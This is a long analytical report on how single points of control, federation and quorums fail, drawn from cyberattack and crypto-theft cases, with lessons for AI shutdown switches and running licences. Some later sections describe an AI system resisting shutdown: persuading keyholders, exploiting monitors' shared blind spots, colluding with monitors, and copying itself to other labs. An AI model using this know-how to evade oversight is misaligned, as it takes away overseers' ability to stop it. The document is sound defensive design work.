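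Since June 15, 2026, Chrome has required authorities to log every precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. The earlier policy only recommended doing so within 24 hours. DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging on June 1, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) describes new requirements intended to make the authorities that Firefox accepts easier for outsiders to understand and audit. An intruder who has captured an authority will ignore such rules, but the browser's check for receipts forces the intruder to choose between a certificate that everyone can see and one that Chrome rejects.

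Certificate Transparency detects misuse but does not prevent it. A log accepts a certificate for google.com without confirmation from the domain's owner that it is genuine. If DigiNotar's intruder had needed receipts, Google could have seen the false certificate soon after July 10, probably early enough to have it revoked before mass interception started 25 days later. An intruder who used a certificate within minutes would still have done some harm before it was revoked, and a small business that never looks at the logs might not notice at all. Even an owner who notices cannot revoke the certificate directly and has to persuade the authority or a browser maker to act.

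The logs also let browser makers drop an authority with less disruption. Chrome can set a cut-off date after which it rejects the authority's new certificates while accepting older ones until they expire. This spares customers the rush that the Dutch government faced. The dates come from the logs' receipts, so a captured authority cannot backdate a certificate unless the logs issue false receipts. The cut-off does not block false certificates issued earlier, but investigators could find them in the logs instead of reconstructing them from tampered servers.

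Chrome stops requiring receipts if it has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of recognised logs, because an outdated browser would otherwise reject legitimate certificates from newer logs. Somebody who could block a device's updates for ten weeks could therefore remove the check. Failing open in this way is a sensible compromise for ordinary browsing, but a component that checks an AI system's running licence should fail closed.

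### One Microsoft key, many organisations

When somebody logs in to an online mailbox, the login service typically gives their device a token, a small signed file that identifies them. The mail service accepts the token if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the signing key can make a token for another person without knowing that person's password.

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key in this way. It reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and affected more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*. Those affected included US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, ambassador R. Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon.

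These organisations had separate administrators, staff and security teams, but that did not protect them because their mail systems all accepted tokens signed by Microsoft. The number of victims was probably limited more by what the spies wanted to read than by what they could reach. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack on Exchange* reports that the key, combined with a second flaw, could have opened any account in the world.

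The key should not have worked on these mailboxes. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* recounts that Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as private email, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it open company and government accounts too. Microsoft had divided its root of trust into two domains, but the software that accepted the tokens did not enforce the division.

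The key was about seven years old when the intruders used it. Its age alone doesn't show poor security, since Chrome accepts some certificate authorities' root keys for up to 15 years. But those authorities usually keep their root keys offline and rarely use them, whereas a login service needs its signing key all the time. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. However, a mistake in replacing a key that everybody relies on could lock everybody out, so an owner who fears an outage has a reason to delay the replacement.

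The US State Department found the intrusion on June 15, 2023 and told Microsoft, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. The department's enhanced logs, which recorded access to individual mailboxes, showed suspicious activity. The system that checks a token's signature can't tell a forged token from a real one, so someone had to notice the unusual mailbox activity. Customers without such detailed logs would have had little chance of noticing it.

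In three of the cases so far, an outsider with its own information noticed the problem before the responsible organisation understood it. Google's browser detected the certificate that DigiNotar had missed, the State Department detected the misuse of Microsoft's key, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents. The State Department was the least independent, because it relied on activity logs from Microsoft's own mail service. An intruder with deeper access to that service might have been able to alter those logs.

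The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the incident was "preventable and should never have occurred". In the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), the board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It also called the company's security culture inadequate, given how many others depend on Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security released the findings with recommendations for industry and government, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*.

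Central control made the repair simpler. Microsoft blocked the known technique by changing its own services, so customers did not have to install a fix. Each DigiNotar customer had to replace its own certificates. But DigiNotar's customers could choose another supplier, while an organisation that no longer trusted Microsoft's login service could not have replaced it within a week.

Microsoft's customers still share this dependence. In September 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, that could have given an attacker administrator rights in almost any organisation using it. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before he disclosed it.

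### When federation limits the damage

People often defend federation by saying that a breach at one member harms only that member. Whether this is true depends on what each member can vouch for. The table extends the earlier illustration, in which each authority has a 0.1% chance of being breached each year, and assumes that all 300 authorities have the same number of customers.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a given site is exposed | Sites exposed by one breach |
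|---|---|---|
| One authority for everyone | 0.1% | All |
| 300 authorities, each limited to its own customers | 0.1% | About 1 in 300 |
| 300 authorities, each able to vouch for any site | 26% | All |

Federation limits damage only in the second row. The third row, which resembles the web in 2011, is worse than a single authority on the first measure and no better on the second. A single authority would also have more money to spend on security than most of the 300, although it would attract more determined attackers. Some systems instead require a quorum of authorities.

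Whoever accepts a credential has to enforce the limit on what each member can vouch for. Microsoft's consumer key had such a limit, but the mail service did not enforce it. In the earlier example of three universities that accept one another's logins, each university should accept logins from a neighbour's service only for that neighbour's own researchers. If a login from that service identifies someone as a local administrator, the cluster should reject it.

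Licences to run AI systems would need the same care. If five laboratories each operate a renewal service, and their machines accept renewals from any of the five, an AI system could keep running at all five by capturing the least secure service. If each laboratory's machines accept renewals only from its own service, a captured service affects only that laboratory. But if a laboratory's model then copies itself onto another laboratory's machines, the first laboratory cannot stop the copy by withholding renewal and has to ask the other to act.

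The laboratories could also publish every renewal in append-only logs, and their machines could reject any renewal without receipts from two log operators. An owner that saw a renewal it had not approved might still have time to cut the power. Logging would do much less against a false order that takes effect immediately, like the wipes at Stryker.

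## The attack on Poland's wind and solar sites in December 2025

Distributed control limits a breach differently from federation, because each site has its own controller and can work without a centre. Poland's wind and solar farms roughly follow this design. On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 of them, cutting them off from the companies that supervised and controlled them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes the attack as the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

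### Local controllers and a distant supervisor

Electricity from a wind or solar farm passes through a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the grid. The substation is normally unstaffed. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, describes its protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and a controller called a remote terminal unit. This controller reports the substation's condition to the regional grid company and carries out the company's remote commands. The company can therefore monitor and adjust many farms from one control room, but a farm can keep generating without its instructions.

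The attackers damaged the remote terminal units, which broke the link between the farms and the grid companies. They also reset communication equipment in a way that would slow repairs. At some farms they erased the local computer that displays the substation's condition, and in two cases they disabled protection relays.

According to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, generation continued because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose communication. This resembles the static stability that keeps Amazon's virtual machines running when the control plane fails. The grid company could not see the condition of the farms that were still running, and any with a disabled relay may have had less protection against an electrical fault.

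### How much electricity was at stake

The affected sites had a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of Poland's supply, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. Averaged over 30 sites, that is about 40 megawatts each, or less than 0.2% of the national supply.

CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but it cites analyses which found that losing all 30 farms would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at the time. In January, Poland's digital affairs minister had said the country came "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. ThaiCERT reports researchers' concern that the attack could have destabilised the grid's frequency and, in an extreme case, caused failures to spread.

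CERT Polska's assessment is more convincing for that day because it concerns these farms and the state of the grid at the time. It might not hold for a sunny spring afternoon, when solar farms supply more of the country's electricity, or for an attack on 300 farms.

The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from July 2026, warns that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The figure seems more likely to refer to heating, because the attackers also targeted a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the threat as one to those customers' heating.

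### Many sites with the same weaknesses

According to CERT Polska's report, the damage occurred at individual substations. The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) mentioned an attack on a system for managing renewable electricity, which might suggest that the attackers had found a central console. They did not need one, because the same methods worked at many farms.

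CERT Polska found similar weak settings across the farms. It also noted that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen login could have opened more than one site. The attackers appear to have automated some of the damage. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, a security firm that helped with the response, gives some reasons why small energy sites are vulnerable: owners build them on tight budgets, many are too small for the security rules that apply to large plants, and their standardised configurations let an attacker repeat the same steps.

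This was a common-cause failure. Spreading generation over many farms had created more targets, but the farms were still similar. If break-ins at different farms had been independent, an attacker would have been very unlikely to succeed at 30 on the same day.

Most of the farms had one manufacturer's remote terminal units and some had another's, but the attackers damaged both kinds because both had similar weak settings, so buying different equipment would not have been enough. The attackers also tried to get into some farms' local computers, but those computers survived because their administrator password was different from the one the attackers knew. Giving every site its own passwords is far cheaper than buying a second make of controller, so an owner should probably do that first.

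All the affected farms also used the same make of device to guard their network connections. The attackers may have selected farms that used it, so the attack does not show that nearly all Polish farms do.

A company with 30 AI clusters could easily create the same problem by deliberately making them identical, since identical clusters are cheaper to run and easier to update. The company could keep most of these benefits by using the same software everywhere but giving each site separate credentials and administrators. One stolen login would then not open every site, though a flaw in the shared software could still expose them all.

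### The heat plants

On the same day, the attackers also struck two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and supply hot water to heat homes.

| Target | What the attackers did | What kept working | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 wind and solar farms | Cut remote supervision and damaged equipment | Electricity generation | Equipment that runs without the centre |
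| Large heat plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to erase its computers | Heat supply | Security software |
| Smaller heat plant, about 50,000 residents | Stopped a turbine and a water treatment system | Heat and electricity for customers | Staff on site |

At the large plant, the attackers used the company's central computer-management system to distribute a program that destroys data. Stryker's intruders used Intune in a similar way, but at the plant, security software detected and blocked the program. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had access to the plant from at least March 2025.

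The attack on the smaller plant shows that separate sites can be connected without their owners realising it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The farm and the plant had no direct relationship, but both had equipment on a private data network managed by a grid company, and the network let equipment at one site contact equipment at another. OpenAI's sandboxes had a similar weakness in July 2026, when supposedly isolated agents found one another through a shared service. CERT Polska now advises plants that cannot check how such a network is set up to trust it no more than the internet.

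The attackers were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. They stopped the controllers of the steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set new passwords so that the staff could not restart them. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, the staff began resetting the controllers and loading backups of their programs. They did not need the attackers' passwords because they could physically reach the equipment. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder, but restoring heat production in midwinter was more urgent.

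Maintenance was under way, so the staff mistook the attack for a contractor's error and reported the failure for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The analysis took more than three months and succeeded only because one router had kept its records through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

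Local staff are well placed to repair a fault, but they may not know that other sites have the same one. In a distributed system, every site could report unexplained failures to a shared monitoring team that cannot send commands. An intruder who took over that team's systems could hide an attack or raise false alarms, but could not stop the sites directly.

### Who carried it out

Investigators agree that the Russian state was behind the attack but disagree about which agency. The security firm ESET blamed Sandworm, a group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Dragos named, with moderate confidence, Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* (June 2026) describes a later ESET report that still attributed the data-destroying program to Sandworm, also with moderate confidence.

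CERT Polska compared that program with Sandworm's earlier ones and found the similarities too general to attribute it to Sandworm. The servers and network devices used in the attack matched those of a different group, which The Record describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). In July, Britain and EU member states formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement accuses the centre of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants, and the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) backs the EU statement. A month earlier, Russia's president had dismissed such European accusations as baseless.

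The FSB attribution now has more support, although CERT Polska has not ruled out some role for Sandworm. According to The Record, CERT Polska's August report did not attribute the attack on the smaller heat plant to anyone.

### What the attackers could not command

The attackers had no single place from which they could command every farm, so they had to break into each one. A grid company's control room would have been a more powerful target because it supervises many farms. Polish grid companies usually require farms to communicate with them over a restricted type of link, which CERT Polska says makes it harder to get from a substation into the company's own network. The farms could also run without the control room, so breaking the link did not cut the power.

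Dragos says that Electrum's earlier attacks on Ukraine mainly targeted centralized infrastructure, including distribution control centres in 2015 and a transmission substation in 2016. Those attacks caused blackouts and the Polish one did not, which seems to favour distributed infrastructure, but SecurityWeek reports that Dragos considered the Polish attack rushed and that it is unclear whether the attackers even tried to cause an outage. For a more disruptive attack, they would have needed time to prepare for each site.

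That extra work is a benefit of distribution, but AI systems are making the work cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the UK institute's simulated company network was $168. At that rate, attacking 30 sites would cost about $5,000. Power stations differ from the simulated network, and the model had some advantages in that test, so this is not a forecast. But it suggests that owners should not rely on attackers running out of time or staff.

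### Reaching every site to stop it

The attack also kept the grid operator from stopping the farms remotely. According to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop, the operator could not control or monitor them as intended. This did little harm on December 29 because the farms were supposed to be running. If the grid had needed less power that morning, the operator might have had to send people to unstaffed substations during snowstorms, or disconnect the farms from its own side of the line. The owner of an AI system that no longer responds to commands would have similar options, such as sending somebody to the building or asking the electricity supplier to cut the power.

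Even without an attack, reaching every site gets harder as the number of sites grows. If each site is in contact 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 30 sites is out of contact at a given moment is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With 300 sites it is about 95%. A grid company that wants to reduce its supply by 5% can usually still do so with a few farms out of contact, but a single unreachable site can undermine the shutdown of a dangerous AI model if the site is running a copy that can copy itself elsewhere.

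The attack cut off Poland's wind and solar farms together, and repairing the link was sometimes difficult. Dragos told SecurityWeek that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. If five crews have to shut down 30 sites in person, and each visit takes four hours including travel, the last site stops after 24 hours. The owner also needs an accurate list of the sites, as OpenAI found when it took ten days to locate the last copy of its model. Shutting everything down is harder still when the sites belong to many operators, as is often the case with AI workloads.

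A running licence, which a site must keep renewing to operate, would remove the need to reach every site to shut it down. But in Poland it would have helped the attackers. They had cut communications at about 30 farms, which would have shut down once their licences expired. The attackers could have taken up to 1.2 gigawatts off the grid without learning how to control the turbines.

An owner could make a site's response to lost contact depend on what the site is doing. A wind farm might keep generating for several days, which would give crews time to reach it. An AI cluster might keep answering customers' questions for a few hours but immediately stop any agent that holds administrator credentials or can start new copies of itself. The AI system must not be able to access the component that enforces these limits, or a system that captured the local controller could ignore them.

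## Quorum systems that were defeated: Ronin and Bybit

An owner can require several keyholders to approve an important order, instead of relying on one console or on thirty local controllers. The best evidence about how such quorums fail comes from digital currency. A company may keep hundreds of millions of dollars behind a rule that five of nine keyholders must sign each withdrawal. Anyone who can satisfy the rule gets the money, so skilled thieves try very hard to do it. Because transactions appear on a blockchain, a public ledger, outsiders can usually see how much a thief took and when.

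The Ronin and Bybit thefts show how quorums fail but give little evidence of how often, because attacks that a quorum stops are rarely reported. They also mostly concern one kind of error, in which an order takes effect when it should not. For an AI system, such an error could force a shutdown or, if the system needs a renewable licence to keep running, grant a renewal its owners never intended.

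### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which held their deposits and paid them back when five of Ronin's nine validators signed the withdrawal. Each validator was a computer with its own signing key.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, one short of the five needed to approve a withdrawal. But Ronin's *Back to Building* recounts that in November 2021 Sky Mavis asked for help with a surge of users, and the Axie DAO, which ran another validator, allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Intruders who got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee in March 2022 could therefore obtain five signatures.

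On March 23 the attackers took 173,600 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, values the loss at about $540 million at the time of the theft. The Record's headline, *More than $625 million stolen in DeFi hack of Ronin Network*, gives a higher figure. Both figures can be right if ether rose by about a sixth in the six days before Ronin disclosed the theft.

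Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed during those six days, because the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out on March 29, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The operators of the other four validators had no part in approving the theft. If the bridge had alerted every keyholder to every large withdrawal, one of them might have raised the alarm the same day.

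The table shows how much concentrating the keys reduced protection. It gives the chance that an intruder can approve a false withdrawal if each separate organisation has a 5% chance of being compromised, the illustrative figure used earlier.

| Who controls the nine keys | Five approvals needed | Eight approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 0.003% | Below 0.0001% |
| One organisation has four keys, five others have one each | 1.1% | 0.0002% |
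| The first organisation can also use a fifth key | 5% | 0.002% |

In the middle row, an intruder must compromise both the large organisation (5%) and at least one of the five others (1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%), a combined probability of 1.1%. With the leftover permission, the intruder needs only the large organisation, so the nine-key system protects the money no better than a single key would, at least against somebody who breaks into Sky Mavis.

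After discovering the theft, Ronin paused the bridge and raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. By the table's arithmetic, this roughly restored the protection that nine separate organisations would have given under the old rule, even with the old permission still in place. It also made withdrawals easier to block. Ronin had chosen five because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck. If each validator were unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the nine would be unavailable about 7% of the time, leaving too few to provide eight signatures. Sky Mavis could also block every withdrawal by itself, since the other five validators could not reach eight.

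Ronin replaced Sky Mavis's validators and began adding more. It had 11 by the time of its postmortem, with a goal of 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. It also planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals. The bridge stayed closed for about three months and was scheduled to reopen on June 28. Sky Mavis promised to reimburse users, partly from a $150 million funding round. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

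Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause, which is only partly convincing. If one company ran 11 validators in a network of 21 that needs 11 signatures, that network would be weaker than the original nine were supposed to be. The forgotten permission mattered at least as much. An AI company could make the same mistake when one manager covers for another on holiday, so it would be better if the delegated authority expired automatically.

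### Bybit: three signers and one screen

At Bybit, a large digital-currency exchange based in Dubai, different people held the keys, so no one person could move customers' money out of its cold wallets, which hold currency offline. On February 21, 2025, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives each had to approve what looked like a routine transfer of ether to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet for everyday payments.

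The executives used a signing page from an outside supplier, Safe. Intruders had altered the page so that it displayed the routine transfer while the executives signed something else. Their signatures gave the intruders control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) reported losing more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. About half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone.

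*The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written by the security firm Trail of Bits on the day of the theft, concluded from early information that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. The later forensic review, summarised by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, traced the attack to one Safe developer's computer. The review found no flaw in the program that counts signatures. The quorum rule worked as designed, since three authorised signers had given genuine approvals.

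The executives who signed could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, each of which held a separate key. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that an investigator at the analytics firm Chainalysis said they approved it without checking its full details there. The mistake is understandable, because people who approve transfers routinely tend to read the clear page and skip the technical details on a small screen, so a second display helps only if a tired person can understand it in a few seconds.

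Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, though it probably didn't cover the developer's computer. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point told the magazine that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving authorised people may look normal. An AI company could have the same problem if its monitor treats any order with enough signatures as legitimate.

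The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) formally blamed North Korea and asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions involving the stolen money. By then the thieves had converted some of it and spread it over thousands of addresses. A finance writer quoted by Communications of the ACM said $40 million had been recovered or frozen, less than 3% of the loss.

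Bybit survived because it had divided its assets among several wallets. It held more than $20 billion, so the intruders got at most about 7.5% of its assets, and the other cold wallets were safe. Bybit borrowed from other firms, and Zhou said it processed all withdrawal requests within 12 hours. An AI company could likewise use separate quorums for separate clusters, so that one deceptive order could not stop or erase everything.

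Trail of Bits sees Bybit as part of a pattern that includes thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital in 2024. It argues that as companies improved their code, attackers turned to the people and procedures around it. Designers of an AI off switch should expect the same shift, because breaking a good signature scheme is much harder than misleading the people who use it.

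### Drift: signers who were persuaded

The theft from Drift on April 1, 2026, depended even more on people. Drift is an exchange that runs mainly as software on the Solana blockchain, and a small Security Council holds administrative powers over it. An attacker rapidly took over those powers and stole about $280 million, according to Drift's statement in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) puts the loss at about $285 million and blames North Korean actors who exploited human trust.

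QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that the attackers manipulated two of five signers into approving and took the money in under 12 minutes. The preparation took much longer, and Drift said in its preliminary findings that the operation began around autumn 2025, when a group approached its contributors at a major industry conference. After the theft, Drift froze its remaining functions and removed the compromised wallets from the quorum.

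A threshold of two out of five is reasonable for freezing an exchange in an emergency, but too low for any action that can move most of the money. If changing who controlled the funds had required four signers, the attackers would have had to win over four people without any of them warning the others.

Six months of relationship-building is a lot of work for human attackers. An AI system could hold many such conversations at once, with little effort, and adapt each one to the listener. It might not need to pretend to be someone else, since keyholders at an AI company may work with the system every day and rely on its summaries. If any two of five keyholders can renew its licence, it only needs to convince the two most sympathetic.

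### Binance and the issuers who could freeze

In the largest of these thefts, the attackers apparently did not need to persuade any keyholder. On October 29, 2026, they took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest digital-currency exchange, most of it in about twenty minutes. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that nobody stole Binance's keys and that its own systems signed the attackers' transactions. An exchange's hot wallets make payments around the clock without human approval. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) said only that the attackers "may" have hijacked the system that triggers the release of money from the vault. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group that the FBI had named in the Bybit case.

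If Donnelly's account is right, stronger protection for the keys would have made little difference. The same would be true of an off switch whose keyholders were all programs that sign any order from one internal service, because an intruder would take over that service instead of going after the keys.

Central control then limited the damage. Tether and Circle issue tokens worth one dollar each and can block any wallet that holds them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. The stolen ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them. Donnelly put the total frozen at $2.84 billion a day after the theft, or about 44% of the amount stolen, compared with less than 3% at Bybit.

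This is good evidence for having a separate organisation that can stop things quickly without the victim's permission. Tether did not need approval from Binance's systems, and the thieves did not control Tether. But the same power lets Tether freeze an honest customer's money by mistake, and someone who captured Tether's controls could do so deliberately.

### How many keyholders there really are

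Ronin, Bybit and Drift each required several approvals, but the number required was a poor guide to how much work an attacker had to do.

| | Approvals required | What gave the attackers enough approvals | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One company's systems and an old permission | 6 days |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 executives | One altered signing page | About 30 minutes |
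| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 signers | Two persuaded people | Same day |

A more useful measure is the smallest number of separate parties or systems that an adversary has to capture or deceive, which was one for both Ronin and Bybit. Anyone can estimate this number for their own quorum by checking, for each approval, who actually controls the key, what displays the order to that person, and where that person learns whether the order is justified. If any of these is the same for enough keyholders to reach the threshold, one compromise could be enough to defeat the quorum.

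If five managers share a laptop-management console, a web page for reading requests and a dashboard, an adversary can defeat the whole quorum by capturing any one of the three. Administering the laptops separately would still leave the web page and the dashboard shared.

The shared web page is easier to replace in an AI shutdown system than in a digital currency system. A currency transaction can contain instructions that few people can read, and Safe said that making transactions easier to verify is a challenge for the whole industry. An AI off switch needs only a few kinds of order, such as "stop cluster 3" or "renew cluster 3 for four hours". A simple device from a different supplier could display the exact order before the key holder signs it, and reject any order it could not display in full.

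The shared dashboard is the hardest to replace. A device can accurately display an order to renew a licence without revealing that the model has been breaking into other companies. To detect such break-ins, keyholders need evidence that the model cannot edit. One keyholder might check the cluster's electricity use on the building's own meter, another might check network traffic recorded outside the cluster, and a third might take reports from outsiders, such as the companies the model might attack. None of these sources fully shows the model's behaviour, but the model would have to falsify three kinds of evidence consistently to deceive all three keyholders.

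Splitting the evidence also means that keyholders will disagree more often, even when nobody is lying, so a three-of-five quorum may fail to renew a licence for a model that is behaving well. That risk is probably acceptable for a research agent with access to powerful tools. A hospital might prefer to give every keyholder all the evidence and accept a greater risk that one convincing falsehood would mislead them all.

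### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

People who have no contact with one another can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, a technique for making software reliable. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority output. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs out of three will rarely fail on the same input.

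*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Programmers at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced only about 130 such tests.

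One likely explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Several careful programmers working separately may all overlook the same awkward geometrical case in a specification. Similarly, five honest, well-informed keyholders in different countries might all assume that a hacking test explains an alert about suspicious activity, as OpenAI's responders apparently did in June 2026.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. The experiment tested whether separate development is enough to make failures independent, and for these programs it clearly was not. The programmers were students solving one particular problem, so there is no reason to expect exactly ten times as many joint failures elsewhere. Voting can still improve reliability,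 though by less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities suggests.

It is also hard to prove that a particular system avoids the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Anyone who could do that much testing could measure the whole system directly, without assuming independence.

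The work involved used to limit the technique, because three programs take about three times as much work to write as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models can now produce extra versions with little effort, and that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share the same misunderstandings, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers at least had different teachers and experience.

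### Letting AI systems vote

Some researchers propose having several AI systems check one another, for instance by voting on whether an action is safe. People can't read everything that thousands of fast agents do, but a panel of models could review each action in seconds. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three smaller models from different developers judged other models' answers better than one large model did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased, since models tend to favour answers from their own family.

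However, they were grading answers, and none of the models being graded was trying to corrupt the panel. Eric Drexler's *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) considers the harder case of untrustworthy AI systems and argues that they will not automatically cooperate against people. Developers can give them different training, information and roles, and reward some for finding faults in others' proposals. Cooperation against the developers becomes harder as the number and variety of systems grow, because each participant has to trust the others not to expose the plan.

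This is a serious argument, and it resembles the reason for giving keys to people in different organisations. The main difficulty is that current models from different companies are less varied than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design had more errors in common. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies, so a developer who picks the best available models for a panel may also be picking ones that fail together.

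A vote can be much less reliable when monitors miss the same actions. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and two must object to stop a run. If their misses are independent, the panel misses 2.8%. If instead all three miss the same 6% of dangerous actions and their remaining misses are independent, the panel misses about 6.5%. Letting any one monitor stop the run would cut the 2.8% to 0.1% but the 6.5% only to 6%, because no voting rule can catch an action that all three monitors miss.

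An AI system that wanted to keep running might deliberately exploit these shared errors, which test questions are not designed to do. It could look for an action that all the monitors would approve, and if it had a copy of one monitor, or was itself a similar model, it could practise in private. The monitors might also cooperate with it deliberately. Drexler argues that good design can make this unlikely, but the OpenAI agents of July 2026 found one another through a shared software service that nobody had intended for that purpose. Those agents had similar goals, which made cooperation attractive, and a developer could give monitors opposing goals. It would still be unwise to assume that separate systems cannot communicate just because nobody built a way for them to do so.

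A panel is still useful. In the pessimistic example, voting reduced the misses from 10% to 6.5%, and reading every action is better than reading almost none. The risk comes from giving the panel's approval too much authority. The earlier rule that any one human responder can pause a run could extend to AI monitors, as long as only people can approve restarts and licence renewals. A corrupted monitor could then cause unnecessary pauses or fail to object, but it could not authorise anything by itself.

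Developers can also measure how independent a panel's monitors are before relying on it, by planting known violations among ordinary actions and recording which ones each monitor misses. If three monitors each miss 10% of the violations and their failures are independent, all three would miss the same violation about one time in a thousand. A rate of 60 in a thousand would be clear evidence of a shared blind spot. Replacing one monitor with a model that catches some of those 60 might then improve the panel, even if the new model is less accurate overall.

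## Quorum systems that have held: Tor's directory and the internet's root key

Quorums work better when their members are separate. Two long-running examples are the nine servers that jointly decide which computers the anonymity network Tor uses, and the groups of volunteers who guard the key used to authenticate the internet's address system. In 2010, when Tor had seven of these servers, intruders compromised two, too few to forge a decision. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the address system's key since it came into use that year. But both systems can take hours, days or even years to do things that an emergency might require in minutes.

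### How Tor's servers agree on a list

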